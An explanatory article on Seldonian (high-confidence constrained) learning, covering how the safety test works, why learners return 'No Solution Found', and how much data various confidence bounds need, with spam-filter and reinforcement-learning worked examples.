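# How much data high-confidence constrained learners need, and how often they return no solution

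## What does it mean for a learner to return no solution?

In high-confidence constrained learning, the user sets a limit on how a model may behave, and the algorithm returns a model only if a test on held-out data establishes, with a confidence the user has chosen, that the model stays within that limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). Researchers often call these algorithms Seldonian. The limit can apply to almost anything that can be estimated from data, such as the gap between a model's errors for men and for women, or how often a dosing rule sends a patient's blood sugar too low. With too few records, the algorithm returns NSF most of the time, even when a good model exists.

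The approach grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to put a lower confidence bound on the expected return of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) without running it. Later that year, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built on this result to describe an algorithm for replacing a working policy with a better one. The user set a floor on performance and a tolerated probability of error, and the algorithm returned either a new policy or NSF. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea from performance to any measure of undesirable behaviour that a user can estimate, and named the family after Hari Seldon, a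 character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The journal version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), added a classification algorithm that lets users type in their own definition of unfairness.

### The guarantee

Suppose an office wants a spam filter. Every filter hides some legitimate messages, and the office will not accept one that hides more than 15% of them. One filter, θ, has a true harm rate of 10%, meaning that it would hide one in ten of all the legitimate messages the office might ever receive. The office does not know this rate and has only past messages that staff have labelled by hand.

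The function g(θ) is a model's true harm rate minus the cap. For this filter, g(θ) = 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The behavioural constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0, so a positive value means the filter breaks the cap. A model's margin, Δ = −g(θ), is how far its true harm rate is below the cap, here five percentage points.

A Seldonian algorithm a takes a dataset D and outputs a(D). It must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

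where the user picks δ, the error tolerance, say 0.05. The probability refers to the data. A given filter either hides more than 15% of legitimate mail or it does not, so no chance attaches to the filter itself. Thomas and colleagues explain the formula by imagined repetition: if one drew a great many complete datasets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would end with a model that violates the constraint.

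That 5% is a share of all runs, including those that return NSF, so δ does not cap the share of bad models among the models that users receive. If the algorithm returns a filter on only one dataset in ten, and returns a bad filter on 5% of all datasets, then half of the filters users receive are bad. In general, this share can reach δ divided by the solution rate, which is the probability that the algorithm returns a model. In practice, errors may be much rarer than δ permits. In the 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues allowed 5% and measured error rates below 0.6% on one test problem and zero on the other two.

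### From data to a decision

The usual design has four steps.

1. Divide the data. The algorithm splits the records into candidate data and safety data, of sizes n1 and n2. The 2015 algorithm and the 2019 regression algorithms put a fifth of the records in the first part and four fifths in the second.
2. Choose one candidate. The algorithm searches, on the candidate data alone, for the model that performs best among those likely to pass the coming test, which it judges by a prediction rule.
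3. Bound g on the safety data. Suppose that the chosen filter hides 100 of the 1,000 legitimate messages in the safety data. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, adds an allowance of 3.9 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The upper bound on the harm rate is then 13.9%, and the upper bound on g is −1.1 points.
4. Return the candidate if the upper bound on g is at most zero, and NSF otherwise. Here the office gets its filter. Had the safety data held only 100 legitimate messages, 10 of them hidden, the allowance would have been 12.2 points and the bound 22.2%. The same filter with the same observed harm rate would have ended in NSF.

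Steps 3 and 4 make up the safety test, and the guarantee depends entirely on them. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, explains that the algorithm is Seldonian however it chooses the candidate, as long as it doesn't use the safety data to do so. With a poor or buggy search, the algorithm therefore returns fewer solutions, but the guarantee still holds. The tutorial also warns against speaking of *the* Seldonian algorithm, because "Seldonian" describes a property and the four steps are one simple way to achieve it.

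The tutorial's version replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test. The t-test usually gives a tighter bound, but it assumes the sample average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian. A user may also impose several constraints, each with its own tolerance. The candidate must pass all of them, so each added constraint gives it another way to fail.

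### Why only one model takes the test

Testing every available filter on all the data, instead of splitting the data, can raise the chance of error. The learner would discard the filters whose upper bound lies above the cap and return the best of the rest, but each test could wrongly pass a bad filter. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with two policies. If a test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to δ, then testing both on the same data can produce a mistake with probability up to 2δ.

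With twenty filters, all truly over the cap and each with a 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one slips through would be 64% if the errors were independent. Tests that share data are not independent, so the true figure can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. For a set Θ of models, Thomas and colleagues give the ceiling on the error as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where δ is the ceiling on the error for each model and |Θ| is the number of models. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. A regression model with real-valued weights has infinitely many possible settings, so its ceiling is 1 and this argument offers no protection. Searching for the best performer adds to the danger,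 since some of the settings searched will look safe only because of quirks in these particular records.

Holding back the safety data removes the problem. The algorithm chooses one filter before it uses the safety data, so those records are a fresh sample for that filter, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. It then tests the filter only once.

The same arithmetic applies when someone runs the whole procedure repeatedly. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of error over k repetitions by min{1, 2δ}. Thomas (2017) corrected this to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. He added that the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k remained unproven because the repetitions share training data.

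### Why the algorithm may return nothing

One might prefer an algorithm that always returns something. No such algorithm can keep the guarantee in general. Imagine that the office has three messages on file. Whatever filter the algorithm returns, there is some pattern of incoming mail under which that filter breaks the cap, and three messages cannot rule the pattern out. Thomas and colleagues therefore count NSF as a legitimate output and define g(NSF) ≤ 0, so that returning nothing never registers as a violation. (The 2017 preprint prints g(NSF) > 0. This is evidently a slip, because the same passage goes on to describe an algorithm that always returns NSF as Seldonian.)

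After an NSF, the user keeps whatever was in place before, which the literature calls the baseline. How safe that is depends on the constraint. In the 2019 paper's simulations of diabetes treatment, a new insulin policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the initial policy did, so falling back on the initial policy automatically satisfies the constraint. The office with the mail filter has an absolute cap, which its current filter may already exceed. If that filter hides 18% of legitimate mail, it will go on doing so after an NSF, even though the convention that g(NSF) ≤ 0 treats the constraint as satisfied. Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable for users who have no baseline and must decide one way or another.

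If NSF counts as safe, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF satisfies the guarantee for every δ, including zero. Thomas and colleagues call it "trivially Seldonian". Such an algorithm is useless, and they rely on the designer's objective function, which measures how good an algorithm is, to give it a low score. Two algorithms can satisfy the same guarantee even if one returns a model on 90% of datasets and the other on 5%. The no-solution rate, which is the probability of NSF over random datasets of a given size, measures this difference.

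How often a learner returns no solution depends on the amount of data, so a single run is little evidence of that rate. UMass' *Plotting*, another tutorial from the same group, notes that one successful run does not show how much data an algorithm needs to return solutions frequently. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents software that plots how often the algorithm returns a model against the size of the dataset, so that developers can weigh the need for data alongside any loss of accuracy. In their synthetic house-price example, the algorithm began returning solutions at roughly 1,000 records.

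### Four causes of NSF

A high no-solution rate is sometimes correct because no model satisfies the constraint. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a user wants both a model's average prediction and its average prediction error to be nearly equal for two groups of people. The gap in average error is the gap in average prediction minus the gap in average true outcome. If the average true outcomes differ by more than the two tolerances combined, no model can meet both demands, and more data only make NSF more likely. The algorithm may still return a model by chance, on at most a fraction δ of datasets, and any such model violates at least one of the demands.

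A second cause is a true harm rate too close to the allowed limit for the amount of data. With 100 legitimate messages in the safety data, the 10% filter passes the Hoeffding test only if it hides two or fewer, which happens about once in 500 samples. The filter is acceptable, but the office has too few messages to show it. A filter with a true harm rate of 14% has the same problem with 1,000 messages, passing less than 1% of the time. This can be partly because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution over a known range, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this generality can require an impractical amount of data.

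The learner can also return no solution because candidate selection picked a poor candidate. Suppose the office can choose between the 10% filter and a more aggressive one that catches more spam but hides 14.8% of legitimate mail. A search that considers only spam caught will pick the aggressive filter, which will almost certainly fail with 1,000 safety messages, though the 10% filter would probably have passed. Overfitting has a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues found in 2015 that with few records, their search tended to choose a policy that looked exceptional on the candidate data and seemed sure to pass, but then failed. This is the multiple comparisons problem again. Here it can leave the user without a solution, but it cannot let a bad model through.

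The last cause is an unlucky safety sample. With 1,000 safety messages, the 10% filter passes if it hides 111 or fewer. It hides 100 on average, but in about 11% of samples it hides more than 111, and the office gets NSF even though the search found an acceptable filter. This cause differs from a thin margin only in degree. With 100 messages the 10% filter fails on an ordinary sample, while with 1,000 it fails only on an unlucky one.

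The user sees the same output whatever the reason for returning no solution. The documentation on Seldonian ML, the toolkit's website, describes a failed run as one where the flag passed_safety is False and the solution is the string "NSF". Hoag and colleagues mention insufficient data and contradictory requirements as causes, but the flag does not distinguish them. An office that gets this result cannot tell from it whether to label more messages or to give up on the 15% cap.

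## How much data does it take to certify one fixed model?

An office that has received NSF and already settled on a filter can work out how many more messages to label. The number depends mostly on the filter's margin. The figures below cover only the safety test, not failures in the search for a candidate.

For the earlier example of the 10% filter with the 15% cap, Δ = 0.05, and δ = 0.05. Suppose the office also wants a good filter to be accepted nine times out of ten, so the chance β of rejecting it is 0.1. All the sample sizes for this office are calculated from the formulas and have not been measured in experiments.

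### The answer from Hoeffding's inequality

Each legitimate message in the safety data counts as 1 if the filter hides it and 0 if not, so the distance R between the largest and smallest possible values is 1. The safety test adds an allowance of R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n2)) to the observed harm rate.

The true harm rate is Δ below the cap, but the observed rate may come out higher than the true one. Hoeffding's inequality limits this too: with probability at least 1 − β, the observed rate exceeds the true rate by no more than R√(ln(1/β)/(2n2)). The filter therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β if both allowances fit inside the margin:

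R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n2)) + R√(ln(1/β)/(2n2)) ≤ Δ

Solving for n2 gives

n2 ≥ R²(√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (2Δ²)

For the office this comes to 2,111 legitimate messages.

That number is sufficient, but it is about twice what the office needs. The filter fails on about 11% of samples of 1,000 messages, and about 1,035 messages bring that down to 10%. The formula's estimate is too high because it uses Hoeffding's inequality a second time, to predict how the filter's results will vary, and the inequality has to hold even for data that vary far more than these. This second use only affects planning, so the office can replace it with a better estimate without weakening the guarantee.

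### The answer from a normal approximation

The t-test treats the average of the records as normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the standard deviation σ of a single record. For a yes-or-no harm with a rate of 10%, σ = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, the same reasoning gives

n2 ≈ σ²(z_{1−δ} + z_{1−β})² / Δ²

With z_{0.95} = 1.645 and z_{0.90} = 1.282, the office needs about 309 messages, a seventh of the Hoeffding figure. Most of the reduction comes from σ, because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a standard deviation as large as R/2, or 0.5 here.

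The figure of 309 messages comes from an approximation. Counting outcomes directly shows that a t-test on 309 messages passes this filter if it hides 36 or fewer, which happens about 85% of the time rather than 90%. Samples with more hidden messages have both a higher mean and a larger standard deviation, and each makes the test harder to pass. Reaching 90% takes about 340 messages. The test also passes a filter whose true harm rate is just over 15% about 5.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This error is small here but gets much worse when harm is rare.

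The office doesn't have to choose between these two tests. Several others give a guarantee as firm as Hoeffding's with less data:

| Test | Messages for a 90% chance of passing | Does the 5% limit hold exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, by the formula | 2,111 | yes |
| Hoeffding, by its actual pass rate | about 1,035 | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 930 | yes |
| Chernoff | about 600 | yes |
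| Exact binomial | about 400 | yes |
| Student's t | 309 by the formula, about 340 by counting | no |

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance observed in the sample and relies much less on the range. The Chernoff bound takes advantage of the low variance of rates near 0 or 1. The exact binomial test calculates the probability of seeing so few hidden messages if the true rate were 15%. It works only for yes-or-no harms, but it seems the obvious choice for those because it needs little more data than the t-test and assumes only that the records are independent. For other bounded measures, *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points to confidence intervals built from betting strategies, which may need fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality.

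An exact bound can require far more than seven times as much data as an approximate one. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues compared two versions of one regression algorithm on synthetic data, with a limit on the gap in average prediction error between two groups. The version with the t-test returned a model more than half the time once it had around 1,500 training points. The Hoeffding version needed around 500,000. Hoeffding's inequality sets a margin that grows with the full range of possible prediction errors, even if most errors are small.

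The normal formula also gives the smallest margin the test can reliably detect with a given sample size. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained language models to be helpful subject to a limit on average harmfulness, as scored by a separate model. In one experiment they reserved 4,000 samples for a t-test. At δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is enough to detect a margin of about 0.046σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the harmfulness scores. They note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the scores were bounded. Scores of this kind have no natural bounds, so bounds would have to be imposed first.

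### When no harm appears at all

The least data any test can need is the amount required when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the cap is p and the safety data contain no harm. A model with a true harm rate of p would produce n clean records in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule such a model out at level δ, this probability must be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p))

At δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 records for a 5% cap and 299 for a 1% cap. Because ln(20) is about 3, the minimum is roughly 3/p for a cap of p. With its 15% cap, the office can't certify any filter using fewer than 19 legitimate messages.

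At the minimum of 59 records, a model passes only if it has no harmful outcomes, so a good model often fails. With a true harm rate of 1% and a cap of 5%, a model passes only 55% of the time. With 93 records, the exact test allows one harmful outcome, and the same model passes 76% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more records than the minimum when the cap is small. Even with no harm in the data, it needs ln(1/δ)/(2p²) records, which is 600 for a 5% cap and 14,979 for a 1% cap. This number grows with 1/p², while the true minimum grows with 1/p, so for a cap of one in a thousand Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million records against a minimum of 2,995. The same problem arises in *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests of whether a system such as a language model understands a subject. One of its tests limits the probability of a ridiculous answer,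 in one case to 0.00052. A test based on the Chernoff bound needed fewer than 10,000 samples. By the formula above, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 5.5 million at δ = 0.05, even if no answer were ridiculous.

The t-test fails in the opposite, more dangerous direction. If no record shows harm, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the allowance is zero and the model passes after as few as two records. Suppose the cap is 1% and a model's true harm rate is 2%. With 50 safety records, the model has a 36% chance of showing no harm and passing, about seven times the error rate the user agreed to. Anyone using a t-test for a rare harm should at least check that the safety data exceed the zero-harm minimum.

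### What makes the number grow

The margin matters most. Both formulas divide by Δ², so halving the margin quadruples the data. At a fixed cap of 15%, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the need rises steeply as the true harm rate gets closer to the cap:

| True harm rate | Margin | Hoeffding formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 2,111 | 309 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 points | 8,441 | 1,499 |
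| 14% | 1 point | 52,756 | 10,311 |
| 14.8% | 0.2 points | about 1.3 million | about 270,000 |

The normal figures grow slightly faster than the rule predicts because σ also rises with the harm rate. The office would do better to find a filter with a lower harm rate than to label a quarter of a million messages for one with a rate of 14.8%. But the office does not know the true harm rate, so it has to guess the margin from past data before it can use the table.

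Raising the confidence level takes comparatively little extra data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the required sample size depends on the tolerated error δ only through a logarithm, so cutting δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, raises the number of messages needed from 2,111 to 3,438. Under the normal approximation, the number rises from 309 to 689. Some of the data is needed because the office demands high confidence at all. If it required only that the observed harm rate be below the cap, about 60 messages would give the 10% filter its 90% chance of passing, but a filter right at the cap would pass half the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) similarly contrasts high-probability guarantees like the Seldonian one with guarantees on the expected value, which are tighter on average but permit occasional violations.

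**Several constraints.** A candidate has to pass the test for every constraint. In the code of UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, another page of the tutorial, each of these is a t-test. A filter with a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests would pass all ten only 35% of the time if the tests were independent. The office can aim for a 99% chance on each test, which gives at least a 90% chance of passing all ten, however the tests are related. If every constraint has the same margin and σ as the harm rate, that takes 568 records instead of 309.

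Users often want a single δ to cover all the constraints, and the usual method is to divide it among them. In their 2017 regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues split a limit on the absolute size of a gap into an upper and a lower limit and tested each at δ/2. Dividing 0.05 among the ten constraints would raise the number of records needed from 568 to 866. For one fixed model, this is more cautious than necessary. A model that violates a constraint passes that constraint's test with probability at most δ, so the chance of returning a model that violates any of the ten is at most δ, even if every test uses the full δ. Dividing does matter when one constraint combines several estimates, such as an upper bound on one group's harm rate and a lower bound on another's, because the conclusion then relies on both bounds being right at once.

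The office can test a constraint on a subgroup only with that subgroup's records. If it adds a 15% cap for messages in Spanish, and 5% of its legitimate mail is in Spanish, the 309 messages become 6,180 and the 2,111 become 42,220. The minimum for a 1% cap rises from 299 to 5,980. The office would save a lot of work by labelling only the Spanish messages.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Thomas and colleagues estimated the gap in prediction error by pairing each record from the smaller group with one from the larger. With 10,000 records and a 5% minority, this makes 500 pairs and leaves 9,000 records unused. If prediction errors vary equally in both groups, comparing the minority's average error with that of the whole majority would cut the estimate's variance almost in half. The difference between two yes-or-no outcomes also has a wider range, from −1 to 1, so R is 2. The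 Hoeffding formula therefore requires four times as many pairs as it requires records for a single rate with the same margin.

### Data from a different policy

In reinforcement learning, the records usually come from a policy other than the one under test. A clinic may have logs from its current insulin policy and want to know how a new policy would do, without trying it on patients. The standard technique is importance sampling, which weights each logged trajectory (the record of one complete run of decisions) by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight is a product over the steps t = 1, …, T:

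w = ∏ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that a policy takes action a_t in situation s_t. Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might.

The ratios multiply across steps. If the ratio can reach 2 at each of a trajectory's 10 steps, a weight can reach 2^10 = 1,024, and a return between 0 and 1 becomes a weighted return between 0 and 1,024. The sample size in the Hoeffding formula is proportional to R², so it grows about a million times, from 2,111 records to 2.2 billion trajectories.

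Part of the loss would remain even with a tighter inequality. Suppose that each trajectory has ten steps, and that at each step the old policy picks between two actions by tossing a coin while the new policy always picks the first. Only about one logged trajectory in 1,024 contains the new policy's ten choices. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and the rest get zero. If the return is always 1, the variance of the weighted return is 1,023, and the normal formula gives about 3.5 million trajectories for a margin of 0.05. If the new policy instead picks the first action 60% of the time, no weight exceeds 6.2 and the variance is about 0.5. A new policy that stays close to the old one can therefore be tested with far less data.

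Thomas and colleagues measured the effect in their 2015 paper on evaluating policies from logged data. They used mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. With 20 steps per trajectory, a weighted return could have exceeded a billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. From these data, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703, for a quantity that can't be below zero.

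To fix this, they capped every weighted return at a threshold, which worked best at around 100 in this case. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. It also reduces the range to the threshold, and the range term in the Bernstein bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n2, whereas Hoeffding's allowance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n2. This raised the lower bound to 0.154. The learner has to choose the threshold before it sees the data used for the bound, so they set aside a twentieth of the trajectories for that choice.

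Even with the better bound, certifying a small improvement takes a lot of data. In a simulator built from a large company's website, the existing advertising policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and a new one about 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. Collecting that many was feasible for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few clinics could do it.

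Approximate bounds need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, had improved data efficiency by an order of magnitude over concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues compared the approaches on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, using lower bounds meant to be wrong 5% of the time. The bound based on the cut-off was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with few samples and approached 5% as the number of samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%. The t-test was cautious because the rare extreme values in this data were good outcomes, so a sample that missed them underrated the policy. It can err in the other direction when the rare extremes are harms, because a sample that misses them makes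 the policy look safer than it is.

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) objects to the t-test because the variance it relies on must also be estimated from weighted data, and to Hoeffding's inequality because the weights have no maximum for some policies. It instead assumes only that the weights have finite variance, and derives a bound from Cantelli's inequality. Raising confidence takes much more data with this bound than with the other two methods. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the data needed for the same allowance by more than 50.

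## How does the learner predict which model will pass?

The sample sizes above apply to one fixed model, but the learner must first choose that model, in a step called candidate selection. A poor choice can mean that the safety test needs many times more data.

According to UMass, a model chosen for performance alone often fails the safety test, as the office's aggressive filter would. The search therefore has to estimate whether each model it considers would pass.

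### The predicted bound

The learner imitates the safety test with the data it has. For each model θ, it computes the average μ̂ and the standard deviation σ̂ of the estimates of g on the candidate data. It then calculates

μ̂ + κ · σ̂ · t / √n2

where t is the value that Student's t distribution with n2 − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ, and κ is the inflation factor. If the result is at most zero, the learner predicts that θ will pass. The real test uses the same formula with κ = 1, and takes μ̂ and σ̂ from the safety data.

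The statistics come from the candidate data, but n2 is the size of the safety data, because the real test's allowance depends on how many records it uses. Suppose the office has 250 legitimate messages in its candidate data and 1,000 in its safety data, and a filter hides 25 of the 250. The observed harm rate is 5 points under the cap, and with κ = 1 the allowance is 1.6 points, so the predicted bound is −3.4 points. Using 250 as the sample size would double the allowance to 3.1 points, and the search would reject some filters that the real test would probably pass.

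In the tutorial code introduced by UMass' *Coding Environment Setup*, the function predictTTestUpperBound takes the list of estimates, δ and a number k. It uses k as the number of records in the formula, and the learner sets k to the size of the safety data.

Some constraints are not simple averages, such as a limit on the gap between a model's error for men and its error for women. UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes how to bound such a gap by computing upper and lower bounds on each group's error, subtracting one group's lower bound from the other's upper bound, and carrying the result through the rest of the formula. During the search, the learner has to predict all of these bounds again for every model it tries. According to Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J*, the number and complexity of the constraints determine how much extra computing the search needs.

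### How the search uses the prediction

The tutorial's code searches with Powell's method, an optimiser that needs only a score for each model it tries and no derivatives. Powell's method cannot handle constraints directly, so UMass' *Candidate Selection* builds them into the score:

- If every predicted bound is at most zero, the score is the model's performance on the candidate data.
- Otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the sum of the positive predicted bounds.

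The constant ranks every model predicted to fail below every model predicted to pass. Without the sum, all the models predicted to fail would tie, and the search would have no direction.

The tutorial fits a line to 5,000 points in which Y equals X plus random noise with a variance of 1. It minimizes the mean squared error, but the constraints require that error to be at least 1.25 and at most 2.0, each with δ = 0.1. The lower limit is artificial and is there to make the constraint conflict with performance. The code puts 2,000 points in the candidate data and 3,000 in the safety data.

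The search starts from the ordinary least-squares line, whose error of about 1 is below the lower limit. Its predicted bound is about 0.32, so its score is about −100,000.3. Moving the line away from the best fit raises the error and lowers the predicted bound. Once the bound reaches zero, the score jumps to minus the error, and the search then looks for a line with less error that keeps the bound at or below zero. The tutorial's run ends with an intercept of 0.584 and a slope of 1.056, and this line passes the safety test.

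Given how the tutorial generates its data, the line's true error is 1 + 0.584² + 0.056², or about 1.345. The predicted bound implies a similar value. The tutorial uses κ = 2, which doubles the allowance to about 0.086, so the search should reject any line with an observed error below about 1.336. With κ = 1, the cutoff would be about 1.292, so each unit of κ raises the cutoff by about 0.04.

The constant −100,000 is low enough for this problem but not for every problem. A model that predicts house prices in dollars has a mean squared error above 100,000 when its typical error exceeds $316, and a failing model could outrank a passing one. Anyone who reuses the code can avoid this by rescaling the data or choosing a lower constant.

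Sometimes the search finds no model that it predicts will pass. Under the tutorial's score, the learner then picks the model with the smallest predicted excess and tests it anyway. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the toolkit's candidate selection also always returns a solution, even one with little chance of passing. The guarantee still holds, but the attempt uses up the safety data. A learner could instead return NSF immediately and keep the safety data for a later attempt.

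### Why the prediction is too optimistic

Suppose the office compares twenty filters, each with a true harm rate of 14%, using the same 250 candidate messages and 1,000 safety messages. With κ = 1, the learner predicts that a filter will pass if it hides 33 or fewer of the 250, which a 14% filter does about 40% of the time. The learner will therefore predict that around eight of the twenty will pass, but each has only about a 25% chance of passing the safety test.

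The search tends to select filters whose harm rate is, by chance, lower in the candidate data than in reality, and it finds more of them as it tries more models. This is the multiple comparisons problem from the first section, but here it affects the prediction instead of the guarantee.

The prediction can be wrong even when the candidate data are accurate. Suppose the office has one filter with a strictness setting, and stricter settings catch more spam but hide more legitimate mail. The search raises the strictness until the predicted bound reaches zero. With κ = 1 and 1,000 safety messages, this happens when the harm rate in the candidate data is about 13.2%. The real test also requires an observed rate of about 13.2% or less, so even if the filter's true rate exactly matches the candidate estimate, it has only about an even chance of passing.

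Both problems are worst when the constraint conflicts with performance. UMass reports that the prediction can work well with κ = 1 when the two are aligned, and attributes the overconfidence in other cases to likely overfitting on the candidate data. The strictness example suggests that overfitting is only part of the explanation. If the best-performing model is far inside the constraint, optimizing performance does not push the search toward the limit, and a small error in the estimate makes no difference.

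### Doubling the interval

The UMass tutorial sets κ = 2 as a remedy. In the strictness example, the search then stops at a harm rate of about 11.7% instead of 13.2%, so the filter can do about 1.5 points worse on the safety data than on the candidate data and still pass. The tutorial calls the doubling "a hack" and says a more principled way to predict the test result, perhaps with a stated confidence, is still an open problem.

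One weakness is that κ multiplies an allowance that depends on the size of the safety data, while the errors it is meant to cover depend largely on the size of the candidate data and the number of models tried. In the example with twenty filters, doubling the allowance lowers the number of messages a filter may hide from 33 to 29, and a 14% filter meets that limit about 16% of the time. If the filters' errors were independent, at least one of the twenty would still meet it with 97% probability. Filters tested on the same messages make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but a search over real-valued weights tries far more than twenty models.

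Doubling can also be too cautious. With plenty of candidate data and only a few models to choose from, the estimates are reliable. The search would still reject a filter with a 12.5% harm rate and choose one that catches less spam, even though the 12.5% filter would pass the real test about three times in four. The right choice depends on how much the office minds an NSF, which a fixed factor of 2 does not take into account.

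### The 2015 algorithm

The idea of predicting the test's result comes from the policy improvement algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015. They wrote each lower bound on a policy's performance as a function of n, the number of trajectories available now, and m, the number the later test would use. When n equals m, the function gives the ordinary bound. Otherwise, it predicts the bound the later test would compute.

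For the version based on a concentration inequality, the predicted lower bound simplifies to

mean − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1))

Here the mean and the standard deviation s come from the n weighted returns, each cut off at a threshold c. The t-test version replaces the two allowances with σ̂ · t/√m. The bootstrap version draws m records with replacement from the n available, averages them, and repeats this 2,000 times. It then derives the lower bound from the spread of the averages, correcting for bias and skew.

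The search scores each policy by its estimated performance if the predicted bound reaches the user's floor, and by the predicted bound if not. The algorithm normalises returns to lie between 0 and 1, so both scores are on the same scale and the search doesn't need a constant like −100,000. If no policy is predicted to pass, the search returns the one with the highest predicted bound.

The 2015 algorithm had no inflation factor. To prevent overfitting when data were scarce, Thomas and colleagues limited how far the new policy could move from the initial policy π0. The search considered only mixtures

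μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π0(a|s)

where π can be any policy and α is between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture must take that action between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever π is. A small α leaves little room for overfitting, but it also rules out large improvements.

The algorithm chooses α by k-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the candidate data into k parts. Thomas and colleagues used 20, or half the number of trajectories if that was smaller.
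2. For a given α, search for the best π on all but one part.
3. Score the resulting mixture on the part left out, using the same objective and the same predicted bound for m trajectories.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one left out, and average the scores.
5. Pick the α with the best average, then run the search once more on all the candidate data.

The scores in step 3 come from records the search has not used, so the luck described above affects them much less. Only the choice of α, a single number, still depends on them.

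Staying near the old policy also makes importance sampling more precise. In the earlier coin-toss example, α = 0.2 turns the policy that always takes the first action into one that takes it 60% of the time, which keeps the importance weights small. Cross-validation can therefore increase the chance of passing even when overfitting is not a problem.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm without cross-validation on Mountain Car, averaging over 100 trials at 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. The algorithm used a fifth of the trajectories to choose a policy and the rest to test it, so at 900 it had 180 for choosing and 720 for testing. The version using the concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it made safe improvements with 900. With 5,000, all three versions jumped to an optimal policy. The bootstrap version needed the least data and the concentration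 inequality version needed the most.

With k-fold cross-validation, the concentration-inequality version needed only 400 trajectories, 80 for choosing and 320 for testing. Thomas and colleagues mention this result in one sentence without showing the data, so it is unclear how often the algorithm succeeded at that size. The version without cross-validation needed 900, but it was tested at only four widely spaced sizes and might have succeeded with fewer, so the drop from 900 to 400 is only a rough measure of how much data cross-validation saves.

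Cross-validation is also slow, because every value of α requires k separate searches. In the version of the algorithm that runs repeatedly as data arrive, Thomas and colleagues used it only until the first improvement. Using it after that took much longer and made little difference.

### Searching with gradients

Optimisers that only compare scores become impractical for models with millions of weights. The toolkit also offers gradient descent. Its developers used this method, with a logistic regression model, to recreate the classification comparisons from the 2019 paper, for which Thomas and colleagues had used black-box optimisation, as Seldonian ML notes. With gradient descent, the learner no longer uses a barrier. It gives each constraint a multiplier λ and minimises

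loss + Σ λ · (predicted upper bound)

while it adjusts λ, increasing it when the predicted bound is above zero and reducing it when the bound is below. This works only if the learner can calculate how the predicted bound changes with the weights, which it can do for an average and a standard deviation.

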